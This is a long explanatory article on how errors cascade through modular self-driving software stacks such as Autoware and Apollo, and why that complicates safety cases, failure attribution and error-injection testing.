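# Error cascades in modular self-driving software and how they complicate the safety case

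## How a modular driving stack works and how an error spreads through it

A self-driving car has to turn sensor readings into steering and braking many times a second. Most developers divide that job among separate programs, or modules, connected in a chain called a modular stack. One module finds the objects around the car, another tracks them over time, another predicts where they will go, and so on down to the one that sends commands to the steering and brakes. Each module works from the output of the one before, so a wrong output early in the chain can cause wrong outputs further down, which is called an error cascade. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) lists being prone to error propagation among the major disadvantages of modular systems. Its example is a fatal Tesla crash in which, by the paper's account, the perception software classified a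 white trailer as sky and the mistake passed down the pipeline.

Cascades matter most to the people who must show that a car is safe enough for the road. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a robotaxi will injure people no more than a given number of times per million miles within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is supposed to drive itself). The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, and evidence such as test results and driving records supports the smallest. With a modular stack, engineers may want to make the smaller claims about single modules. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that if the interfaces are fixed, engineers can secure each module independently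 and later update it without securing the whole system again, provided it performs to its specification. Cascades make this harder, because the harm a module's error does depends on how the other modules respond to it.

### From sensor to brake

Autoware, an open-source driving stack, publishes its internal message formats, so we can follow one pedestrian through the software. Suppose a woman is about to cross the road ahead of the car. The table shows the messages that lead from the sensors to the brakes. The tracking rate is the default in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which covers the current version, 2.0.0. The other rates, from Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, are what developers observed in a 2023 version, not requirements.

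| Handover | Content of the message | Messages per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection to tracking | Boxes with a class label and a score | 10 |
| Tracking to prediction | Objects with an ID, position and velocity | 10 |
| Prediction to planning | The same objects with possible future paths | 10 |
| Localization to planning | The car's own position, heading and speed | 50 |
| Planning to control | A path with speeds, called a trajectory | 10 |
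| Control to the vehicle | Steering angle, speed and acceleration | 33 |

Baidu's Apollo, another widely studied stack, runs at a similar rate. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* that most of its components run at least 10 times a second and some run 100 times. One second of driving can produce over 100 messages, and a single planning message can hold more than a thousand numbers.

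The woman first appears in the software's data as a patch of points from the lidar, a laser scanner. Autoware's default detector is a neural network that divides the space around the car into cells 0.32 meters wide, so a person half a meter across covers only a cell or two. For each object it finds, the network outputs a box, a label and a score, and it keeps only boxes that score at least 0.35. If the woman scores 0.34, the detector reports nothing, just as it would for an empty road. The labels are also coarse. Autoware's messages are carried by the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose *ObjectClassification* message definition has twelve labels, including "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "unknown", but none for a person pushing a bicycle.

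A box also can't show details such as whether she is looking at the car or at her phone. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) points out that later modules cannot recover such details, and that the uncertainty of a detection is often lost at this handover too.

The tracker matches each new box to the objects it is already following, gives every object an ID and estimates its velocity. It passes on its current estimate but not the history of detections. The output still includes uncertainty. For example, ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics* includes a covariance, a numerical measure of likely error, for position, velocity and acceleration.

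Much of that information is lost in the next step. The prediction module uses the map to extend the woman's track into possible future paths. In ROS's *PredictedPath*, a path has a list of positions, the time step between them and one confidence value from 0 to 1. The planner may therefore receive a path with confidence 0.7 that puts her in the lane two seconds from now, but no estimate of how far she might be from that position.

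The planner computes a trajectory from these paths and other inputs. Autoware's *Planning* lists the car's own position and speed, traffic signals, a grid map that marks blind spots, and raw obstacle points that have no shape or velocity. If the car should give way, the speeds along the trajectory fall to zero before the crossing. The trajectory message doesn't include the woman, so the controller receives the same kind of trajectory for a pedestrian as for a stop line. The planner publishes its reasons for stopping on a separate channel for outside systems.

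The controller then turns the trajectory into a target steering angle, velocity and acceleration, such as a deceleration of 3 meters per second squared. According to Autoware's *Control*, the automatic emergency braking check also takes the predicted objects and raw obstacle points directly from perception, so it can react to something the planner has missed.

### Faults, errors and system failures

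The steps of a cascade are a fault, which is a defect in a module; an error, which is a wrong output or internal state; and a system failure, which is a wrong outcome on the road, such as a collision. Suppose the detector recognizes people in long dark coats poorly because its training data contained few of them. That weakness is a fault, and it may have no effect for months. One evening the detector outputs no box for a woman in a long dark coat, which is an error. If the car then hits her, that is a system failure.

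A fault produces an error only under the right conditions, and most errors never become system failures. Developers count on this, because a stack that needed perfect perception could hardly drive at all. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal, though it does aim to provide a platform on which others might achieve it.

### What can happen to an error

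Later modules may absorb an error so that the car still behaves correctly, which is called masking. If the detector misses the woman for a single frame, a tenth of a second, the tracker moves her track forward at its last known velocity, the next detection confirms it, and the car brakes as it should. Masking depends on the design of the receiving module. In an earlier Autoware design, a merging step waited for results from two detectors before combining them, so if one result was missing, it produced no output for that frame. The current tracker publishes on a timer and fills such a gap with predicted positions.

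An error may also pass through unchanged. If a sensor has slipped in its mount and every box sits half a meter too far left, the woman's estimated velocity is still correct, because the tracker computes velocity from differences between positions and the constant offset cancels out. Her predicted path is half a meter too far left along its whole length, so the planner leaves half a meter too much room on one side of her and half a meter too little on the other.

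If the offset changes from frame to frame, the error can grow. Take a simple tracker that computes velocity from two positions measured a time Δt apart, and let the earlier position be wrong by ε. The velocity is then wrong by ε/Δt, and the position predicted for a time T ahead is wrong by

ε × T/Δt.

If measurements are half a second apart, a 0.2 meter position error grows to 1.2 meters in a three-second forecast, six times the original error. That is enough for the forecast to place a pedestrian on the curb when she is stepping into the lane. Real trackers average over more frames, which reduces this amplification but does not eliminate it.

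In other cases the effect comes late. Suppose the detector labels the woman as a traffic cone while she stands waiting. For ten seconds this makes no difference, since a cone and a waiting pedestrian both stay where they are. Then she steps off the curb, the prediction module still treats her as something that does not move, and the planner keeps the car at the same speed. An engineer who examined only the last two seconds of the recording would find a bad prediction without seeing where the error began.

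Finally, two errors that would be harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose the tracker overestimates the woman's velocity. The next detection would normally correct the estimate, but glare hides her from the detector for half a second, and the track moves ahead of her at the wrong speed. When she reappears, she is too far from her track for the software to match the two, so the tracker starts a new track with no history and, for the moment, no reliable velocity. If the original velocity had been right, the software could have matched her to her track despite the glare. Wan and colleagues' summary of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes a related loss of tracking history, caused by changing class labels.

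### When the right answer arrives late

An output whose content is correct is still an error if it arrives too late. Autoware describes delay as a gap between the perceived and the actual situation, which may lead the system to plan for conditions that have changed. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 meters a second. If the message that first reports the woman is half a second late, braking starts about 7 meters further on, even though her position, label and velocity were correct when measured.

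Some delay is normal because the tracker, planner and controller each run on their own timer, and a message that arrives just after one run has to wait for the next. At the rates in the table, those waits can add up to about 230 milliseconds, or 3 meters of road at 50 km/h, excluding computation time. Autoware's tracker compensates by moving each track forward to the time of publication, but it can't do this for a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van and doesn't have a track yet.

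A new message can also contain old data. One of Autoware's optional detectors combines lidar with camera images, and if a camera stops sending, the detector keeps using that camera's last image, however old it is. The output still arrives on schedule, so its timing doesn't show that some of the data is old. Autoware's designers advise against this kind of detector where camera data often drops out. A module that instead waits for all its inputs passes the delay of the slowest one to everything downstream.

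### The closed loop

The errors described so far run one way, from sensors to brakes. On the road, the chain is a loop, because the car's motion changes what its sensors record next. Braking tips the cameras forward. As the car gets closer, more laser points land on the woman, which may raise her score above the detector's threshold. She may also see the car slow down and decide to cross.

An error in a downstream module can therefore cause an error upstream. Suppose a planner error makes the car drift toward the right-hand edge of its lane. A parked van now blocks the view of the crossing, so the detector misses the woman behind it and the car brakes too late. Someone working backward from the collision would first find the missed detection in the perception module, even though the planner error led to it.

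The software itself contains feedback loops. In one Autoware configuration, tracked objects are fed back to the detection stage to help retain objects that a detector briefly loses. This is meant to mask errors, but it could also prolong them. If a cloud of steam produces enough laser points to start a false track, that track may help sustain the false detection. Localization has a similar loop, in which the car's estimated position feeds back into the step that matches laser scans to the map.

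Tampuu and colleagues consider it a major advantage of modular designs that engineers can trace a malfunction to its initial source. This is harder in a loop, where a module's output may affect its own input a second later, so which error came first depends on how far back one looks. Ullrich and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers let prediction and planning influence each other. Circular reasoning between the modules may then lead to undesirable behavior even when every value passed between them is permissible, and they argue that checking modules one at a time is not enough in such cases.

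### End-to-end networks

The main alternative is an end-to-end network, a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or driving commands without handovers between modules. Because engineers don't decide in advance what information to pass on, the network can use clues that a list of boxes would leave out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. However, an end-to-end network has few intermediate outputs to inspect when something goes wrong. Whether its benefits justify this drawback depends on evidence about designs meant to stop errors from spreading.

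Modular designs still dominate in the 2026 sources. Ullrich and colleagues describe the current state of the art this way, with growing use of AI in the individual modules. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* keeps the rule-based stack as the default and lets users choose a learned planner instead. That planner takes tracked objects as input, so the stack still loses information in the handover from detection to tracking. Autoware's code also includes a network that maps six camera images directly to trajectories, but the standard launch package leaves it out.

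The term "end-to-end" is loose. In July 2025, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Tier IV, a company that develops Autoware, would introduce an "end-to-end architecture" at 50 locations in Japan from early 2026. The tasks named in the report were predicting the movement of surrounding objects and generating the car's trajectory. That is closer to a learned planner inside a modular stack than to one network running from camera to steering wheel.

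## Why a count of system failures does not identify the module at fault

Suppose a car has 20 collisions in a million simulated driving scenes. That number is a system failure count, which includes every wrong outcome of the whole car but does not show which module erred. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that fails to stop and hits the vehicle ahead. The count goes up by one whether perception missed that vehicle or a misconfigured control module never sent the brake signal.

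### Two stacks with the same count

In the simplest case, errors are rare and occur separately, so no scene contains more than one. Let module i make eᵢ errors per million scenes, and let pᵢ be its propagation probability, the chance that one of those errors ends in a system failure. The expected number of failures per million scenes is then

e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ.

A failure count gives only the total of this sum. The table shows two invented stacks in which only perception and planning make errors.

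| Per million scenes | Stack A | Stack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that propagate | 1% | 1.9% |
| Planning errors | 10 | 1 |
| Share of them that propagate | 100% | 100% |
| System failures | 10 + 10 = 20 | 19 + 1 = 20 |
| Failures after halving perception errors | 5 + 10 = 15 | 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 |
| Failures after removing all planning errors | 10 | 19 |

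Cars running stacks A and B crash equally often, but halving perception errors removes a quarter of the failures in stack A and almost half in stack B. The two teams should therefore have different priorities.

Testing perception on its own wouldn't help the teams, since both detectors make 1,000 errors. In stack A it could even mislead them, because perception makes a hundred times as many errors as planning but causes the same number of failures. The teams could also halve the perception errors and count failures again, but this takes a lot of driving. Counts of rare events vary by roughly the square root of their expected value, so another million scenes would give overlapping ranges of about 15 ± 4 failures in A and 10.5 ± 3 in B.

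The module to repair may also be different from the one that errs. Suppose the planner in stack B slowed down for uncertain detections, and this halved the share of perception errors that propagate. Failures would fall to 10.5, just as they would if perception itself had improved.

### The same error is more dangerous in some traffic

Propagation probabilities depend on the road as well as the software. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculated a sum like the one above for perception errors on highways. They multiplied the error rate by the chance that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. To estimate that chance, they searched HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways, for moments when the car ahead was braking or the gap to it would close within five seconds.

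Moments when a severe miss could become a collision made up 31% of driving time at 80 to 100 km/h but only 12% at 130 to 180 km/h. Across all speeds, about 20% of severe misses could become collisions. At a fixed miss rate, a detector would cause more than two and a half times as many collisions per hour in the slower range as in the faster one. A company's failure count could therefore change just because it moved its cars to different roads.

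The model has no term for planning errors because Oboril and colleagues assume that a formal set of safe-distance rules handles them. An engineer who applied that assumption to stack A would attribute half the failures to the wrong module. The model also treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent, which may not hold if, for example, low sun dazzles the cameras at rush hour.

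Even the number of errors depends on whether you count each miss or each frame it lasts. In 1.4 hours of recordings, a lidar detector made three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Oboril and colleagues counted these as 17 errors and estimated a severe collision every 0.4 hours. With three errors, the same calculation gives one every 2.3 hours, almost six times as long. Neither figure describes a real robotaxi, because the detector was an academic one and they assumed worst-case traffic. They plan to include the duration of errors in later work.

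### A better module can make the stack worse

The example with two stacks also assumed that after perception errors are halved, the remaining ones are just as likely to propagate. In practice, the remaining errors may be more harmful than the old ones. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Fixes That Fail*, using a system in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images and two others use its output to detect cars and pedestrians. They trained the depth model with a different objective, which cut its test error from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors on the new output.

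Both detectors got worse as measured by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with objects found and falls with false detections. One design's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians. The other design's car score fell by a similar amount, but its pedestrian score hardly changed.

The car result probably arose because the new depth model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result is harder to explain, because the test included only people within 20 meters, where the new model's depth estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had made training harder. When they removed them from the training data, the new depth model did raise the score, from 30.5 to 34.2.

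They also construct a case in which two upstream models make errors that cancel out. The downstream model gives perfect answers until someone corrects one of the upstream models, and retraining doesn't restore its accuracy. These results concern detection scores and toy classifiers rather than collisions, but they are a good reason not to assume that failures will fall in proportion to a module's errors.

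### Failures that need two errors

The sum is no longer correct when two modules err in the same scene. Each pair of modules then needs its own term, e₁₂p₁₂, where e₁₂ is the number of scenes in which both err and p₁₂ is the chance that the two errors together cause a failure that neither would have caused alone.

A third stack might have 20 failures that each require both a perception error and a planning error. Correcting either module would prevent all 20, so if each module gets credit for the failures its repair would prevent, the credits add up to 40. In other scenes, both errors can be present when either alone would have caused the crash. Correcting only one module then prevents nothing, so both get zero credit.

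A failure cannot be attributed to a single module when errors in two modules were both necessary to cause it, or when either error was sufficient alone. Counterfactual replay reruns a failure with one module's output corrected. Correcting either module would prevent the failure in the first case, which implicates both, but would not prevent it in the second, which implicates neither.

If the modules' errors were independent, they would coincide too rarely to matter much. In stack A, perception errs in one scene in a thousand and planning in one in a hundred thousand, so both would err in one scene in a hundred million. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that current tools look for the single most likely cause, and describes this as a limitation even though a failure is unlikely to have several causes.

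That probability is small only without a common cause, a single condition such as glare that makes several parts fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a useful approximation. If two parts each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, then both fail together with probability

ρp + p².

If two modules each fail in one scene in a thousand and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail in one scene per million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to 11. In a stack with 20 failures per million scenes, joint failures could therefore make up one of the 20 or more than half of them. Cascades make errors in a driving stack likely to be correlated even without a shared cause such as glare.

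### How many simulated crashes have a single erring module

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, counted how often only one module erred before a crash. They ran Pylot, an open-source modular stack, in the driving simulator CARLA and used two existing tools to search for crashes for six hours each. AVFuzzer is designed to find collisions efficiently, and BehAVExplor to find a varied set of dangerous scenes. Both started from the same four situations: merging onto a highway, exiting one, and turning left or right at an uncontrolled intersection.

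| Only module in error before the crash | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction | 17 | 57 |
| Planning | 23 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| No single module | 47 | 190 |
| All crashes | 98 | 265 |

Almost half of the crashes AVFuzzer found, and 72% of those BehAVExplor found, could not be tied to one erring module. Among the remaining crashes, planning looks like the weakest module for AVFuzzer and prediction looks like the weakest for BehAVExplor, though both tools tested the same stack. Which module appears to be at fault depends on which scenes a tool searches.

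#### Separating a module's own errors from inherited ones

To fill in such a table, Wang and colleagues must decide whether each module has erred. They can't simply compare every output with the truth, because a module may have inherited its error from an earlier one, so they judge the later modules against the input those modules received. Wan and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the Tempe crash, where a wrong prediction could have come from the prediction component or from misclassifications in perception.

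The perception score measures how much each detected box overlaps the true box from the simulator, with more weight given to nearby objects. The prediction score compares the predicted path with the path the other car really followed, shifted by perception's position error at that moment. If perception puts a car half a meter too far left, a predicted path half a meter too far left counts as correct.

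The planning measure checks whether the planned path runs into the predicted positions of detected objects, even if those predictions are wrong. The control measure compares the planned position and velocity with the car's actual position and velocity one step later. In the main experiments, the researchers count a module as having erred if its measure exceeds a threshold at any time in the half second before the collision. They attribute a crash to a module only if it was the only module that erred.

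This is a sensible way to separate the modules, but it doesn't remove every inherited error. Suppose perception got a car's position wrong by 0.2 meters half a second ago but has it right now. The method has nothing to shift, but a velocity computed from those two positions still puts the forecast for half a second ahead off by 0.2 meters. For a nearby car, that exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the crash would count as a prediction failure even though the error began in perception. The perception measure also ignores labels, so a mislabeled pedestrian could show up only as a bad prediction.

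The perception formula, as printed, also creates a problem in the other direction, because it gives even a perfect box an error that grows with distance. A single object halfway to the edge of the detection range is enough to reach the threshold of 0.5. This error could move some crashes into the "no single module" row.

In some of the 47 and 190 crashes, one module's error may have caused the crash while another module made a harmless error at the same time, so these figures aren't a count of failures with joint causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a single module might have prevented some of these crashes. The table still shows how often a search for a single erring module fails, even in a simulator where the true position of every object is known.

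#### What happened when they added noise

Wang and colleagues also tested how often errors in a module lead to a failure. They picked 100 scenarios at random in which the car had driven normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted each box by up to 10%, 20% or 50%. For prediction and planning, they moved the points of the path, with limits set in meters. The table gives the average share of scenarios that ended in a failure.

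| Noisy output | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception boxes (10%, 20%, 50%) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Predicted paths (0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Planned path (0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The 0.06 seems to be a mistake, since its three runs (0.03, 0.01 and 0.09) average 0.04. The repeats also vary a lot. With high noise in perception, one run had failures in 9% of scenarios and another in 29%.

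At low noise the car coped in at least 97% of scenarios, so masking is common in this stack. It is harder to tell which module is the most sensitive, because the researchers chose the three noise levels separately for each module, and a 50% change to a box and a one-meter change to a path have no common scale. Prediction seems the most sensitive in the high-noise column, but at 0.5 meters of noise, which appears in both the prediction and planning rows, planning has the higher failure share (0.31, against 0.17 for prediction). Even these two errors are not equivalent, because one is in another car's expected path and the other is in the path that the car itself will drive.

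The shares can't go into the failure-rate sum either. The noise affected every box or path in a scenario, so the shares don't measure the chance that a single error propagates. Calculating the sum also requires the rate at which each module makes errors of that size in normal driving, which this experiment did not measure.

#### Searching for crashes one module at a time

MoDitector, the tool the paper is named after, searches for crashes caused by a module the user has chosen. It changes the weather and the movements of other vehicles, runs the new scenario and scores it. The score rises as the car comes closer to a collision and as the chosen module's errors exceed the average for the other modules. The tool is more likely to start the next round from scenarios with high scores.

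Averaged over three repeats of each three-hour run, MoDitector found 216.7 crashes in which only the chosen module had erred: 55.3 for perception, 75.3 for prediction, 71.7 for planning and 14.3 for control. The best older method, BehAVExplor, found 79.0. (Its results for the individual scenarios add up to about 85, which hardly changes the comparison.) Scenarios generated at random produced about 70, so older tools designed to find crashes were barely better than random generation at finding ones that a developer could trace to one module. Targeting a module also mattered, since MoDitector's total for prediction fell from 75.3 to 33 without the part of the score that singles out a module.

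Wang and colleagues conclude from the totals that prediction, planning and perception are less robust than control. That may be true of Pylot, but the totals come from a search that targeted each module in turn, so they don't estimate how failures would divide among the modules in ordinary traffic.

As a check, the researchers replayed the crashes with the chosen module's output corrected. This prevented the collision in 89% of cases for both perception and prediction, and in every case for planning and control. The planning and control result is limited evidence that the module was at fault, because its "correct" output was to brake immediately, which would prevent many collisions whatever had caused them.

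### The case for bounding failures module by module

A safety case might not need to identify the module at fault if engineers could show by testing the modules separately that failures are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that this takes far less data than testing the system as a whole. Both worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems.

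To tell whether an end-to-end network fails with probability ε or 2ε, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer they would probably see no failures in either case. For a target failure probability of one in a billion, that means about a billion examples.

For a modular system they prove a lemma. Let g₁ to gₖ stand for failures of the k submodules, and suppose that all of them work at least half the time. Then

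P(system failure) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ)] + P(system failure | all submodules work).

The proof goes through the submodules in order. If the first fails, the proof counts a system failure, which is the worst case. If the first works, the proof treats the second the same way, and so on. This leaves the probability that each submodule fails given that the earlier ones worked, which is at most 2P(gⱼ) under the "half the time" assumption.

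The proof does not require the submodules to fail independently, so the lemma holds under any dependence between them. A simpler and tighter bound also holds, without the factor of 2 or the assumption, because every system failure happens either when some submodule has failed or when none has.

The bound can be very loose, though, because the lemma does not account for masking. If every error in stack A counts as a submodule failure, the first part comes to 2 × 1,010 = 2,020 failures per million scenes, when the true number is 20. The same calculation gives 2,002 for stack B. Engineers could tighten the bound by counting only the errors that would cause a failure, but they would then need the propagation probabilities, which depend on the rest of the stack.

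#### The residual term

The last term in the lemma is the probability that the system fails when every submodule works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe such failures, such as a tire explosion, as beyond the developers' control and assume that this probability is close to zero.

In a modular stack, the term has to cover much more than tires. It covers every crash in which each module meets its specification but the combination fails, such as when several acceptable delays add up to a late stop. It also covers the circular reasoning between prediction and planning that Ullrich and colleagues warn about.

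Good submodules work almost all the time, so the residual term is close to the failure probability of the whole car in normal driving. To show by testing alone that the term is below one in a billion, engineers would again need about a billion examples. The lemma saves data only if they have some other reason to believe that the modules work together safely.

#### Where the saving in data comes from

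The saving comes from a separate result about each submodule. If the car hits another vehicle only when its camera and radar systems both miss it, and the two misses are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, which can be tiny even when neither probability is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some dependence, in which earlier misses make the next one at most c times as likely as usual. With three systems that each miss one case in a million and c = 1.1, the chance that all three miss is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

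If neither system missed any of a million test examples, we could be 95% confident overall that each misses at most about 15 in a million. If c is close to 1, the chance that both miss is then at most about 2 in 10 billion. Testing the combined system directly on the same million examples would only show that this chance is at most 12 in a million.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) similarly concludes that conditions on the components can establish safety with less data than road testing whole vehicles. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds a restriction. If a developer combines camera, radar and lidar into a single picture of the world, the sensing systems aren't independent, although their fields of view may overlap. Each system has to be able to do the job without the others.

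Unlike the lemma, this result depends heavily on near-independence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, now with Shaked Shammah, apply it to three sensing systems with a majority vote in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). If each system misses a danger with probability at most p and reports a false one with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². They conclude that about 10⁵ examples per system, instead of 10⁹, would be enough for a target of 10⁻⁹.

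When p is 10⁻⁵, the bound meets that target only if c is below about 1.7. Under the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues, the correlation between two systems' errors would have to be below 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The 2017 paper gives physical reasons for near-independence. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while a lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, and the bound treats those two kinds of error separately. These differences make a low correlation plausible, but an argument without measurements is weak support for a requirement as precise as 7 in a million.

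Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations, but only between small image-classification networks. Two networks with the same design and training data had an error correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters. With different designs, different starting weights and separate training data, the correlation fell only to 0.58. Giving networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits lowered the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving in data. Cameras and radars differ more than these views do, so their errors may well be less correlated.

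It is hard to show how much better two systems are than one. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, in their most favorable case, two fully independent systems would cut the required test data by a factor of almost 29,000, but a correlation of 0.01 reduces that factor to about 100. To show that the correlation is low enough for a target of one in a billion, engineers would need roughly 3 to 14 billion examples, about as many as for testing the whole system directly.

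## Experiments that put errors into one module

In error injection, engineers deliberately corrupt one module's output or internal state and observe how the rest of the stack responds. Because they know which module is wrong, and when, they can measure how often its errors lead to system failures, which they can't learn from a count of those failures alone. Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they added noise to Pylot's modules.

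### Designing an injection study

An injector often sits between two modules. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes one for an autonomous racing car. A module publishes its messages under a slightly changed name, and the injector republishes them under the name the next module expects. Normally it copies each message unchanged, but during a test it alters whichever part the engineers selected. Neither module's code has to change.

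Engineers can also inject errors closer to the hardware. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests on physical computing hardware connected to a simulator. The tests delay sensor data, shift the recorded mounting positions of sensors, and flip single bits in the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU).

Where engineers insert an error determines what the experiment tests. If they delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, they learn how the tracker, predictor and planner respond to the missing detection, but not how likely the detector is to miss that pedestrian.

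Researchers also choose the error's size and duration. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers four levels, from mild to extreme, and applies a fault to consecutive frames, with clean frames before and after. Duration can matter more than size, since a tracker that can bridge one missing frame may lose a pedestrian who goes undetected for twenty.

Engineers may measure the effect of an injected error as a wrong message in the next module, a changed steering command, a near miss or a collision. The further downstream they measure, the more chances the software has had to mask the error. So a study that counts changed commands will usually report more propagation than one that counts collisions, even on the same software.

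Finally, these experiments need more than one run without the injected error for comparison, because simulators and driving stacks behave a little differently each time.

### One intersection, 18,356 crossings

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025; current version November 2026) uses this design. In the simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street while five cars with the right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. A simple control program looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to pass through it.

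The researchers corrupted the list of vehicles just before it reached this program. They ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with injection switched on, spread over 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence. Both sets of runs included ordinary sensor noise, so perception was imperfect even in the baseline.

The published regression implies that the car crashed in about 1.3% of baseline runs. The table shows how each type of error changed the odds of a collision.

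| Error in the list of vehicles | Odds relative to baseline |
| --- | --- |
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| All vehicles in a 40° to 60° blind region are missing | 4.9 |
| Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 |
| The list is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 |
| All distances are wrong by the same random percentage | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The odds varied widely around these averages. Rotating the positions 25° to the right made the odds 7.2 times the baseline, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no measurable difference, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. When the missing or phantom vehicle was first in line, the odds were 6.1 times the baseline, but when it was third, they were 0.24 times the baseline. The probability that a missed detection propagates therefore varies, even at one intersection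 with one control program.

The averages also include many runs in which no error occurred. For "permanent" errors, the software decided at random at the start of each run whether to introduce the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. An error that is certain to occur would have a larger effect than the table shows.

This creates a problem for the study's other measure, the closest distance to another vehicle, which averaged 8.62 meters in the baseline runs and 1.73 meters less in the runs with permanent errors. The five probabilities average 18%, so about 82% of the runs with permanent errors contained no error. If those error-free runs had matched the baseline, the distance in the other 18% would have had to be about 9.5 meters shorter on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance. Something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs.

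The collision results may share this problem, which could explain why some errors seemed to make the car safer. They are still more believable, because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of an error, from about the baseline at 5% to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. A better comparison would use the runs in which the draw failed, since they came from the same batch.

### Why many errors disappear

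The control program in that experiment had no second source of information, but a real stack often has one. Gan, Whatmough and colleagues found this in *BRAUM* (2022) when they injected 14,196 errors into 23 of Autoware's programs over 30 days. Some errors were bit flips in the processor. Others imitated attacks, for example by deleting a detected object or moving the car's estimated position by 5 to 300 meters. A third group imitated software bugs by adding random values to a program's output.

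The researchers first repeated the same simulated drive 5,000 times without errors to learn the normal range of every output. After each injection, they checked whether the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes fell far outside that range. If not, they worked backward through the stack to find the program that had masked the error.

| Where the error entered | Share that reached the commands |
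| --- | --- |
| Lidar filters (two programs) | 0% |
| Perception (seven programs) | 0% |
| Localization by matching laser scans | 23.4% |
| Setting speeds along the path | 36.3% |
| Smoothing the commands | 69.2% |
| Passing on the final commands | 80.6% |
| Deciding the driving state | 100% |

Perception errors disappeared because this version of Autoware combined its sources twice. It first compared camera boxes with lidar boxes and discarded any camera box without a match. Then it merged the remaining boxes with the raw lidar points and treated a space as occupied if either source showed something there. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the lidar points reflected from her still marked that space as blocked.

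Arithmetic masks some errors too. Localization multiplies the car's velocity by a short time step and adds the result to the old position. A velocity error of 1 meter per second that lasts a tenth of a second therefore shifts the calculated position by only 10 centimeters. The tracker described earlier instead divides by a short time step, which amplifies position errors.

Other errors have no effect because the software doesn't use the corrupted value at that moment. One planning program reads the car's position only when a check involving crosswalks succeeds. A position error that has no effect on an empty road might therefore affect the program's output near a crosswalk.

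The 0% for perception probably understates the risk. Merging boxes with laser points can restore a missed object but can't remove a false one, and the comparison step keeps lidar boxes that have no camera match. By that description, a phantom object from the lidar detector should reach the planner. The test drives may not have included a situation where such an object mattered.

The threshold could also hide serious errors. Gan and colleagues counted an output as corrupted only if it lay outside the normal range by more than three times the mean value. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may send commands within that range. They point out that the measure can also overstate the danger, because the software often corrects a changed command in the next cycle before it does any harm.

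Autoware has changed since then, so these percentages don't apply to the current version, although its planner still receives raw obstacle points. The results are still a useful contrast with the intersection study, where a missing vehicle raised the odds of a crash fivefold because the researchers removed it from the only list the control program had. In the older Autoware, the errors entered before the software combined its sources. Combining sources can also fail, and *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests this by corrupting the sensor data that Apollo's perception software combines.

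### Random errors and carefully chosen ones

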